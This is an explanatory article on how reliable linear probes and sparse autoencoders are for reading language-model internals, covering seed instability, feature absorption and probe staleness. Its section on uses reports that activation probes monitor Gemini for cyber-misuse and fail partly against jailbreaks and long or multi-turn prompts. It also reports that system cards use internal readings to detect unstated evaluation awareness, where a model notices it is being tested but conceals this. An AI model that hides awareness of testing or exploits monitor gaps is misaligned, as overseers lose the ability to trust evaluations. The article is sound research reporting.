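# How reliable are the tools used to read the internals of AI models?

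## What are these tools, and what would make one reliable?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model, rather than what it writes. Developers choose how a language model learns but not what it learns, and training produces billions of numbers with no explanation of what they mean. Researchers therefore build tools that turn a model's internal activity into claims a person can examine, such as "the model represents this request as harmful". Much of this work uses two tools. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, breaks those numbers down into a long list of parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Both give readings for almost any input, and researchers disagree about how much to trust them.

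### What the tools read

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector of each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ

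h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the vector at any layer as the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added, leaving aside some rescaling steps. This running vector is called the residual stream, and most probes and sparse autoencoders are applied to it.

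Researchers spent years studying single neurons, one number at a time, and found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular explanation called the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more features than its vector has numbers, as long as each feature is active only rarely. A feature here is a concept as the model represents it, typically as a direction, meaning a particular mix of all the numbers in the vector. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both look for directions.

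### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations separate requests for help with a cyberattack from ordinary coding questions. The researcher collects examples of both, labels them, runs each through the model and saves the activation h at a chosen layer. Training then fits a list of weights w and a single number b so that the score

score = w·h + b

comes out high for attacks and low for everything else. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation points along the direction w. The usual training method squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes. The language model itself stays as it was.

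Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind applied this recipe to its Gemini models. A prompt has many tokens but only one label, so their simplest probe averages the score over all the tokens. A short harmful passage in a very long prompt can have little effect on that average, so some of their other probes take the highest score instead. The word "probe" also covers small nonlinear networks, and their best probes are of this kind.

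To act on a score, someone has to pick a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also sets off more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold using data held out from training, and gave false alarms the most weight.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. This measure doesn't require a threshold. The alternative is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless inputs trigger the probe, then reports the share of harmful inputs it catches.

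A monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in use. If the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the harmful inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 22% at 0.1%. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) treats high recall at a low false-positive rate as most important because a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable.

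### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for a concept that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its training data are activations, which researchers collect by running a large body of text through the model, and its task is to rebuild each activation from a few parts. It has two halves:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)  (the encoder)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out  (the decoder)

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, the basic unit of the autoencoder, and σ is a rule that sets most entries to zero. Each latent also has a direction in activation space, which is one column of W_out. The decoder multiplies the directions by their strengths and adds them up to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h. In the original version, training minimizes

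‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes active latents, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty adds up the sizes of the entries of z instead of counting the active latents, because a count does not change under small adjustments and so gives the training procedure no slope to follow. As Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could lower this sum without making z any sparser, by shrinking every entry and lengthening the matching directions to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

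Researchers often grade the reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that it captures, where 1 is perfect. The variation it misses can matter a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

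Two numbers describe the shape of a sparse autoencoder. Dictionary size is the total number of latents, and Barez and colleagues report sizes from 2 to 16 times the length of the activation vector. The number of active latents is how many are on for a given token, which is between 32 and 150 for some common designs. With a vector of 4,000 numbers and a dictionary 8 times as long, such a design would have at most 150 of its 32,000 latents active, or under half a percent. The main variants differ in how they enforce or arrange this sparsity.

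| Variant | How it keeps latents sparse |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero; the penalty λ pushes most of the rest down to zero |
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest latents for each token |
| BatchTopK | Keeps an average of k per token across a batch, so one token can use more and another fewer |
| JumpReLU | Keeps a latent only above a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent |
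| Matryoshka | Nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to rebuild the activation without the rest; works together with the rules above |

The penalty in the ReLU version also weakens latents that should be strong. TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty. In BatchTopK, whether a latent stays on for one token during training depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so the same activation always gives the same output.

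Latents come out of training without labels. To label one, researchers gather the passages on which it fires most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the passages share. A second language model can then use the description to predict where the latent will fire on other text, and the accuracy of its predictions gives an autointerpretability score. The label is a hypothesis based on a sample, often only the strongest examples. Many researchers call the autoencoder's units "latents" because "feature" already has several meanings. The distinction also matters in practice, because a latent is part of the tool and researchers still have to show whether the model has a matching feature.

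### Where the readings are used

Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind already uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Because Gemini computes its activations anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read the same prompt. In their best arrangement, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones, about 8% in one test, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

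Laboratories also cite internal readings when they assess whether a new model is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April, uses studies of the model's internals to help assess how well its conduct matches its developer's intentions. One subject is unstated evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested but does not say so. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists internal readings under the reliability of the assessment itself, so Anthropic uses them to help judge how far to trust the behavioral tests.

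The results are reported as precise figures. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), quotes the card for the later Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of test conversations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how the awareness changes behavior. A more basic worry is that a rebuilt set of tools might not find the same eight-point gap.

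One safeguard is to confirm a tool's reading by other means. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's researchers examined it with a newer tool that translates activations into sentences. They report that they checked the tool's findings with independent methods (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

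### Reliability and validity

A measuring tool is reliable if it gives the same reading when nothing relevant has changed. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg, then 74, then 68 for the same person within a minute is unreliable. A tool is valid if it measures what its reading is said to measure. A scale that shows exactly 70 kg every time under the label "body fat" is reliable but not valid, because it is measuring weight. Repeating the measurement won't reveal this fault. To find it, someone has to compare the scale with another way of measuring fat, or test it on two people of equal weight and different build.

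Probes and sparse autoencoders can fail in either way. A high AUROC shows that a probe's scores agree with the labels in a test set, but not what the probe detected to produce those scores. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations of a model's internals by five criteria, which the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026) describes in plain terms: how accurately an explanation identifies the process behind a behavior, how complete it is, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. Consistency is close to reliability as defined here, while accuracy and verification belong with validity.

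### How a reading goes wrong

A reading can change with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training or evaluation run. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, and Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half of the latents recur when only the seed differs. Linear probes vary less because their standard training loss has no separate local minima, or low points, where different runs could get stuck. Among the Gemini probes, different random starts gave widely varying results, especially for the nonlinear ones, so Kramár and colleagues trained many and kept the best.

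A reading can also appear in a null model, a control in which the structure being looked for is absent by construction. An untrained network with random weights is one example. If a tool finds equally convincing "concepts" there, its findings in a trained model are weak evidence that training put them there. (Neuroscience has a famous case, a brain scan that showed apparent activity in a dead salmon.)

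A probe may also detect a property that is merely correlated with the one it is meant to find. If every attack in a probe's training set mentions malware and none of the harmless prompts do, a probe for security vocabulary will score just as well as a probe for harmful intent. But the vocabulary probe will wrongly flag a network administrator who asks how to remove a virus. Harmful cybersecurity requests look very much like legitimate defensive ones, so the Gemini team also trained its probes on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks. Sharkey and colleagues argue that probes detect correlations, so what a probe finds need not be a variable that the model's computation uses.

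A tool that passes tests on familiar inputs may still fail under distribution shift, when the inputs it is used on differ from those it was built on. Gemini probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. New probe designs helped with length, but multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) remained partly unsolved. Sparse autoencoders also depend on their training text. In work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, those trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had them.

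Finally, the model can change while the tool stays fixed. Developers often update a finished model by fine-tuning, which means training it further, sometimes with LoRA, a form that takes less compute because it learns only a small add-on to the weights. They may also apply quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to reduce the cost of running it. After any of these changes, the same text can produce a different activation. If the activation moves from h to h + Δ, the score of a frozen probe, whose weights w stay fixed, changes by w·Δ. The score therefore shifts unless Δ is at right angles to w, and a threshold that once gave 1% false alarms may now give 5%, or may let attacks through. This loss of accuracy is called staleness, and it can occur even when the update had nothing to do with the concept the probe was built to detect.

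## Does training a sparse autoencoder twice give the same features?

Only some of the features are the same. Two runs that differ only in their random seed usually reconstruct activations about equally well, but each learns some latents that the other lacks. The number of unshared latents depends on the type and size of the autoencoder and on the rule for deciding that two latents are the same.

### Matching latents between runs

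The latents of an autoencoder have no fixed order. Shuffling them, with each latent keeping its own encoder and decoder weights, leaves the output exactly as it was. Latent 12 of one run therefore has no special connection to latent 12 of another, and a comparison has to start by looking for each latent's counterpart. Most studies compare directions in the decoder by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

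which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

Researchers then pair the latents in one of two ways. Nearest matching pairs each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B, so several latents in A can have the same partner. One-to-one assignment gives every latent its own partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. A pair counts as a match if its cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but it is far above the similarity expected by chance. In 768 dimensions, the size of the activation vectors in the smallest GPT-2 model, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

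The pairing method seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched latents. The choice of summary figure matters more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest counterpart, the fraction of latents with a similarity above 0.7, and a stricter count that also requires the encoder weights to give the same pairs. With an average of 0.8, every latent could have a partner at 0.8 and pass the threshold, or 60% could have a perfect partner while the other 40% have one at 0.5 and fail.

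Neither the average nor the fraction measures whether matched latents fire on the same text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can point the same way and never fire together, or be at right angles and always fire together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both direction and firing in TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M, a small open model. The matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but of the latents active on a token in at least one run, only 40% were active in both. Each run had 40 latents active per token, so roughly 17 of the 40 would change after retraining.

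### How many latents come back

In an early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 learned similar latents from two different seeds. A variant trained only to preserve the model's final output did not, which suggested that many different sets of latents could produce that output.

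Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained TopK autoencoders on identical text in identical order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared only if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. Two runs with 32,768 latents on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two runs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

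Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. In a set of nine, about 35% of an average run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Failing to find a latent for a concept in one autoencoder is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

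Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. Features overlapped more across seeds in ReLU autoencoders than in TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, seem to report the opposite. On Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven autoencoder types, and TopK reached an average matched cosine of about 0.80. Much of the conflict probably comes from the measurement. Paulo and Belrose used a threshold, while Song and colleagues used an average. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results for each type. Their ReLU autoencoders had many latents that hardly ever fired, which pulled the average down.

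Rare latents matched least well in their TopK runs too. The rarest group had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. Pairs with a low cosine usually differed in meaning. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions out of 10, and pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while no lower band averaged more than 4.1. Although the average cosine was 0.80, about one pair in six fell into those lower bands.

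### Which latents come back

A latent that is missing from a second run might still turn up in most others. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 of them active per token. All 96 received the same activations in the same order. For each latent in one run, the researchers estimated a reappearance probability:

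p = (number of other runs with a latent at cosine 0.7 or above) / 95

They called a latent stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if p was at most 0.05. Many latents came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The average p was about 0.75, so a typical pair of runs shared about three-quarters of their latents. This is well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, probably because these dictionaries were smaller and the encoder weights did not have to match.

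The researchers repeated the experiment with other types of autoencoder. HierarchicalTopK, in the table below, trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Type (Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2) | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
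| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU autoencoders were by far the most stable and also the least accurate. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for what looks like the same TopK setup. They also vary by model and layer. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. It was 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 47% in a layer of Pythia-160M when the dictionary had 65,536 latents. Increasing training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share in the main setup, but it leveled off at about 8%.

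Stable and unstable latents respond to different kinds of text. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. When a language model described the latents, it used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable ones and 11% of the stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only these descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

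To see how much stable and unstable latents contribute, the researchers masked some of each, setting their strengths to zero before the decoder runs. Unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers masked N random stable latents in one test and 4N random unstable ones in the other, with ten random draws for each N. Masking the unstable latents barely changed explained variance, while masking a quarter as many stable ones lowered it considerably more. When the researchers put the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2, its next-token predictions got only slightly worse with the unstable latents masked, and much worse with the stable ones masked.

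These results are averages over ordinary web text. A latent that fires once in ten thousand tokens can hardly affect the average, so the unstable latents could still matter on the rare inputs that safety researchers worry about.

Suvorikova and colleagues also found that disagreement between runs was concentrated in weakly active latents. They measured each latent's energy, which is its average squared strength. They then used optimal transport to divide that energy among the latent's counterparts in another run so that the total mismatch was as small as possible. Across three small models and two dictionary sizes, the lowest-energy latents, which together supplied 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch. The highest-energy latents, which together supplied 50%, accounted for 16–29%.

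Their method also shows that a match can be lopsided, which a simple count of matches would hide. Two latents from different runs both fired most on "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned almost 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this covered only 55% of the second latent's energy.

### Different directions in the same space

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the variation comes from a choice of axes. Suppose that one run learns the three ordinary axes of space, e1 = (1, 0, 0), e2 = (0, 1, 0) and e3 = (0, 0, 1), and that another run learns

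a = (2, 2, −1)/3,  b = (−1, 2, 2)/3,  c = (2, −1, 2)/3

The new directions each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. For example, a·b = (−2 + 4 − 2)/9 = 0. Both sets therefore span three-dimensional space, and any vector built from one can also be built from the other. The first axis, for instance, is e1 = (2a − b + 2c)/3. The cosine between an axis and a new direction is one of the new direction's coordinates, which is either 2/3 or −1/3. A threshold of 0.7 finds no matches, even though the two sets span the same space.

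One set can be better than the other because it represents the activations with fewer active directions. Reconstructing e1 takes one direction from the first set but three from the second, and one of those three needs a negative coefficient, which most sparse autoencoders don't allow. If the activations mostly lay along the three axes, training would favor the axes. The choice remains ambiguous when the data don't clearly favor one set, or when a small subspace contains more directions than the autoencoder can distinguish.

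To look for this pattern in GPT-2, the researchers measured how many dimensions each group of latents occupies. They put the decoder directions of a group into a matrix and computed its singular values σ, which show how strongly the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is then

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ),  where pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

The effective rank of a set of directions is m if they spread evenly over m dimensions, and it falls toward 1 as they bunch along a single line. In groups of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable ones. The main axes of the unstable group in one run also closely fitted the unstable groups in other runs. A simple classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents by their direction worked about as well on a new run. So the unstable latents occupy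 much the same region in each run, even though the individual latents differ.

However, that region has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 132 dimensions. Some agreement between runs would therefore occur by chance. The classifier's result is harder to attribute to chance, because the classifier had to separate unstable directions from all the others.

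Gerasimov and colleagues tested the crowding explanation on synthetic data, where they knew the true directions. They created 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them generic and 20 crowded into a single plane, and added up eight at a time to make artificial activations. TopK autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane better than chance. The experiment shows that crowding can cause seed dependence, but they acknowledge that it does not prove crowding causes all of the instability in real models.

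### What changes with dictionary size

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the number of latents the researcher chooses, as well as on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether an autoencoder with enough latents would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic, so that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

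Researchers compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. When a latent made the reconstruction worse because it duplicated existing ones, the researchers replaced those with it. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to decide in advance which latents were new. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fired on "make sure", and the smallest autoencoder, which lacked this latent, rebuilt activations noticeably worse on text where it was active.

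Some latents in a larger dictionary are finer versions of a single latent in a smaller one, which researchers call feature splitting. Others resemble several of the smaller dictionary's latents merged together. Leask and colleagues explain merging with an example of three colors and three shapes. Six latents can describe any of the colored shapes, but each description needs two, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. The sparsity penalty favors the nine-latent dictionary even though it adds no information.

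To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts captured only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the breakdown is far from complete, but it suggests that the Einstein latent is not atomic. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes on the task at hand.

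### Proposed remedies

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, its average autointerpretability score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary one. It did slightly worse on two tests of removing a chosen concept by masking latents (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107), though differences this small may be due to seed noise in the benchmark. The method requires training several autoencoders to produce one. The further training made some of the selected latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

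Other remedies restrict what a single run can learn. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, require each direction to be a blend of examples from the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with this method on text, so they left it out of their comparison and give no stability figure for it.

Wang and colleagues proposed ordered latents in the same year. The first few latents must rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, and so must each longer stretch from the start of the list. This gives training runs less freedom to arrange the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues report that ordering the latents improves consistency, but they did not measure this themselves. They did measure HierarchicalTopK, which uses a related nesting. It cut the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8% and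 lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876 (see the table above).

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in stages. They first allowed negative strengths, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions. This raised the overlap between active latents on Pythia-160M from 0.40 to 0.63, but it also raised reconstruction error from 0.166 to 0.177. They then added a penalty that keeps the directions of jointly active latents closer to right angles, and the overlap dropped to 0.53. A more powerful encoder brought the error down to 0.148, the lowest of all, but the overlap fell to 0.38, slightly below the original 0.40. The same encoder had made the runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data, so agreement there was a poor guide to agreement on a real model.

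Song and colleagues ask researchers to routinely report how consistent their latents are, preferably broken down by how often the latents fire. Measuring consistency requires at least two training runs, and the result needs a baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, compares the matched cosine between seeds with that between two random dictionaries of equal size. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability across seeds, along with the shares of dead and duplicate latents.

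### One useful decomposition, or an unfinished search?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up activation space and should not be taken as a full list of the features the model uses. They argue that the training loss has many local minima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. Barez and colleagues likewise advise presenting the results as one valid approximate decomposition. On this view, a latent can be useful even if it doesn't appear in another training run, as long as it helps someone predict or change what the model does.

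Song and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They cite a mathematical result about sparse dictionaries, which assumes that every activation is a sum of at most k directions, that the autoencoder rebuilds it exactly, and that no two different sparse combinations give the same activation. With varied enough data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions. Song and colleagues think better designs and training can reduce the current inconsistency, and they argue that even a merely useful decomposition is worth more if its parts are stable.

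Real autoencoders do not meet the conditions. The main TopK setup on GPT-2 left about 11% of the variance unexplained, and Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to be equally accurate while activating different latents. The leveling-off at 8% also suggests that more training alone will not solve the problem. However, the very low unstable shares in Gemma 2 suggest that the problem is much milder in some models. Gerasimov and colleagues' results also do not rule out a position between the two, in which some of the model's units are subspaces with several dimensions. An autoencoder that describes such a subspace with single directions would have to choose them somewhat arbitrarily.

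Even if two runs with different seeds agreed perfectly, their latents might not match the model's own units. Two runs with nine latents each could both learn one latent per colored shape, even if the model represents color and shape separately. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement for finding the model's own units. The dispute matters most for claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose recall an early hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so verify a property such as "a model will never lie". Such verification would require a complete list, but a single run misses interpretable latents that another run finds.

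## Does a latent fire whenever its concept is present?

Often it does not. A latent with a clear label can fail to fire on text that plainly contains the concept, and the usual way of labeling latents hides these failures. The training objective causes some of them, so they would remain even if every training run produced the same latents.

### False alarms and misses

A latent can fire when its concept is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire when the concept is present (a miss). False alarms lower precision, the share of firings that are correct, and misses lower recall, the share of the concept's appearances on which the latent fires. Suppose a text has 200 words that start with S, and a latent for such words fires on 98 of them and on 2 other words. Its precision is 98%, but its recall is 49%.

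Labels usually come from a latent's strongest examples. These can include a false alarm, which may stand out because it doesn't fit the rest, but not a miss, because the latent fired on all of them. An autointerpretability score also fails to measure misses unless some test passages contain the concept without making the latent fire.

### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a systematic cause of misses. They chose a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word, and trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma 2 2B to find a direction for each letter. Then they searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, for the latent closest to each direction.

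In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model can name that word's first letter and a probe detected the letter. Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired instead.

Latent 1085 pointed only slightly along the S direction. Its cosine of 0.12 was about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption because the latent for the word had absorbed the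 information about its first letter.

Absorption makes the autoencoder sparser at no cost in accuracy. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The word always starts with S, so its activation is s + t. Two arrangements rebuild it exactly:

| Arrangement | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Total strength on "short" |
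| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | direction s, strength 1 | direction t, strength 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | direction s, strength 0 | direction (s + t)/√2, strength √2 | about 1.41 |

The second arrangement only requires the S latent's encoder weights to be s − t. The S latent then fires with strength s·(s − t) = 1 on an S word that has no latent of its own, and with strength (s + t)·(s − t) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Both arrangements give perfect reconstruction, but the sparsity penalty is lower when the S latent is off. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of their k places for another latent.

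Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. When the general feature also varied in strength, absorption was sometimes partial. In one case the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00, so a user who ignores weak activations would miss it too.

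### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of clear absorptions divided by the number of words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. An absorption counts as clear only if none of the letter's main latents fires and a single other latent dominates the model's answer. The rate probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. Chanin and colleagues still found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity.

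The benchmark paper *SAEBench* (2025) also counts partial absorption. Its score is the average share of first-letter information that absorbing latents carry in place of the main ones. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports scores of 36.3, 33.1 and 26.3 out of 100 for sparse autoencoders at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, with a spread of about 20 points around each.

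The absorption rate depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. The absorption rate was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka's nested dictionaries help because the smallest must reconstruct the input without the specialized latents, so gaps in its general latents raise the training loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the dictionary was large enough to give that name its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still fired on the name. The Matryoshka design explained slightly less variance (0.70, compared with 0.72) and took about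 50% longer to train.

All these rates are for first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. The rate for a concept such as deception could be higher or lower.

### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Small dictionaries suffer less from absorption, but they have another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace to the reconstruction error. If an autoencoder has fewer latents than the model has features, and some features tend to occur together, it merges parts of them into one latent. Suppose there is a latent for feature A but none for feature B, and B is present in 30% of the cases where A is. A latent that points purely along A misses B in those cases, which gives an average squared error of 0.30. If its direction also includes an amount c of B, the error becomes

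0.3(1 − c)² + 0.7c²

This is lowest, at 0.21, when c = 0.3. Training therefore mixes some of B into the latent, even though B is usually absent when the latent fires.

The same mixing can happen in a large dictionary if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, and many papers treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present at a time. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

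The faulty autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. An autoencoder built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same L0 limit. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would therefore discard the correct one.

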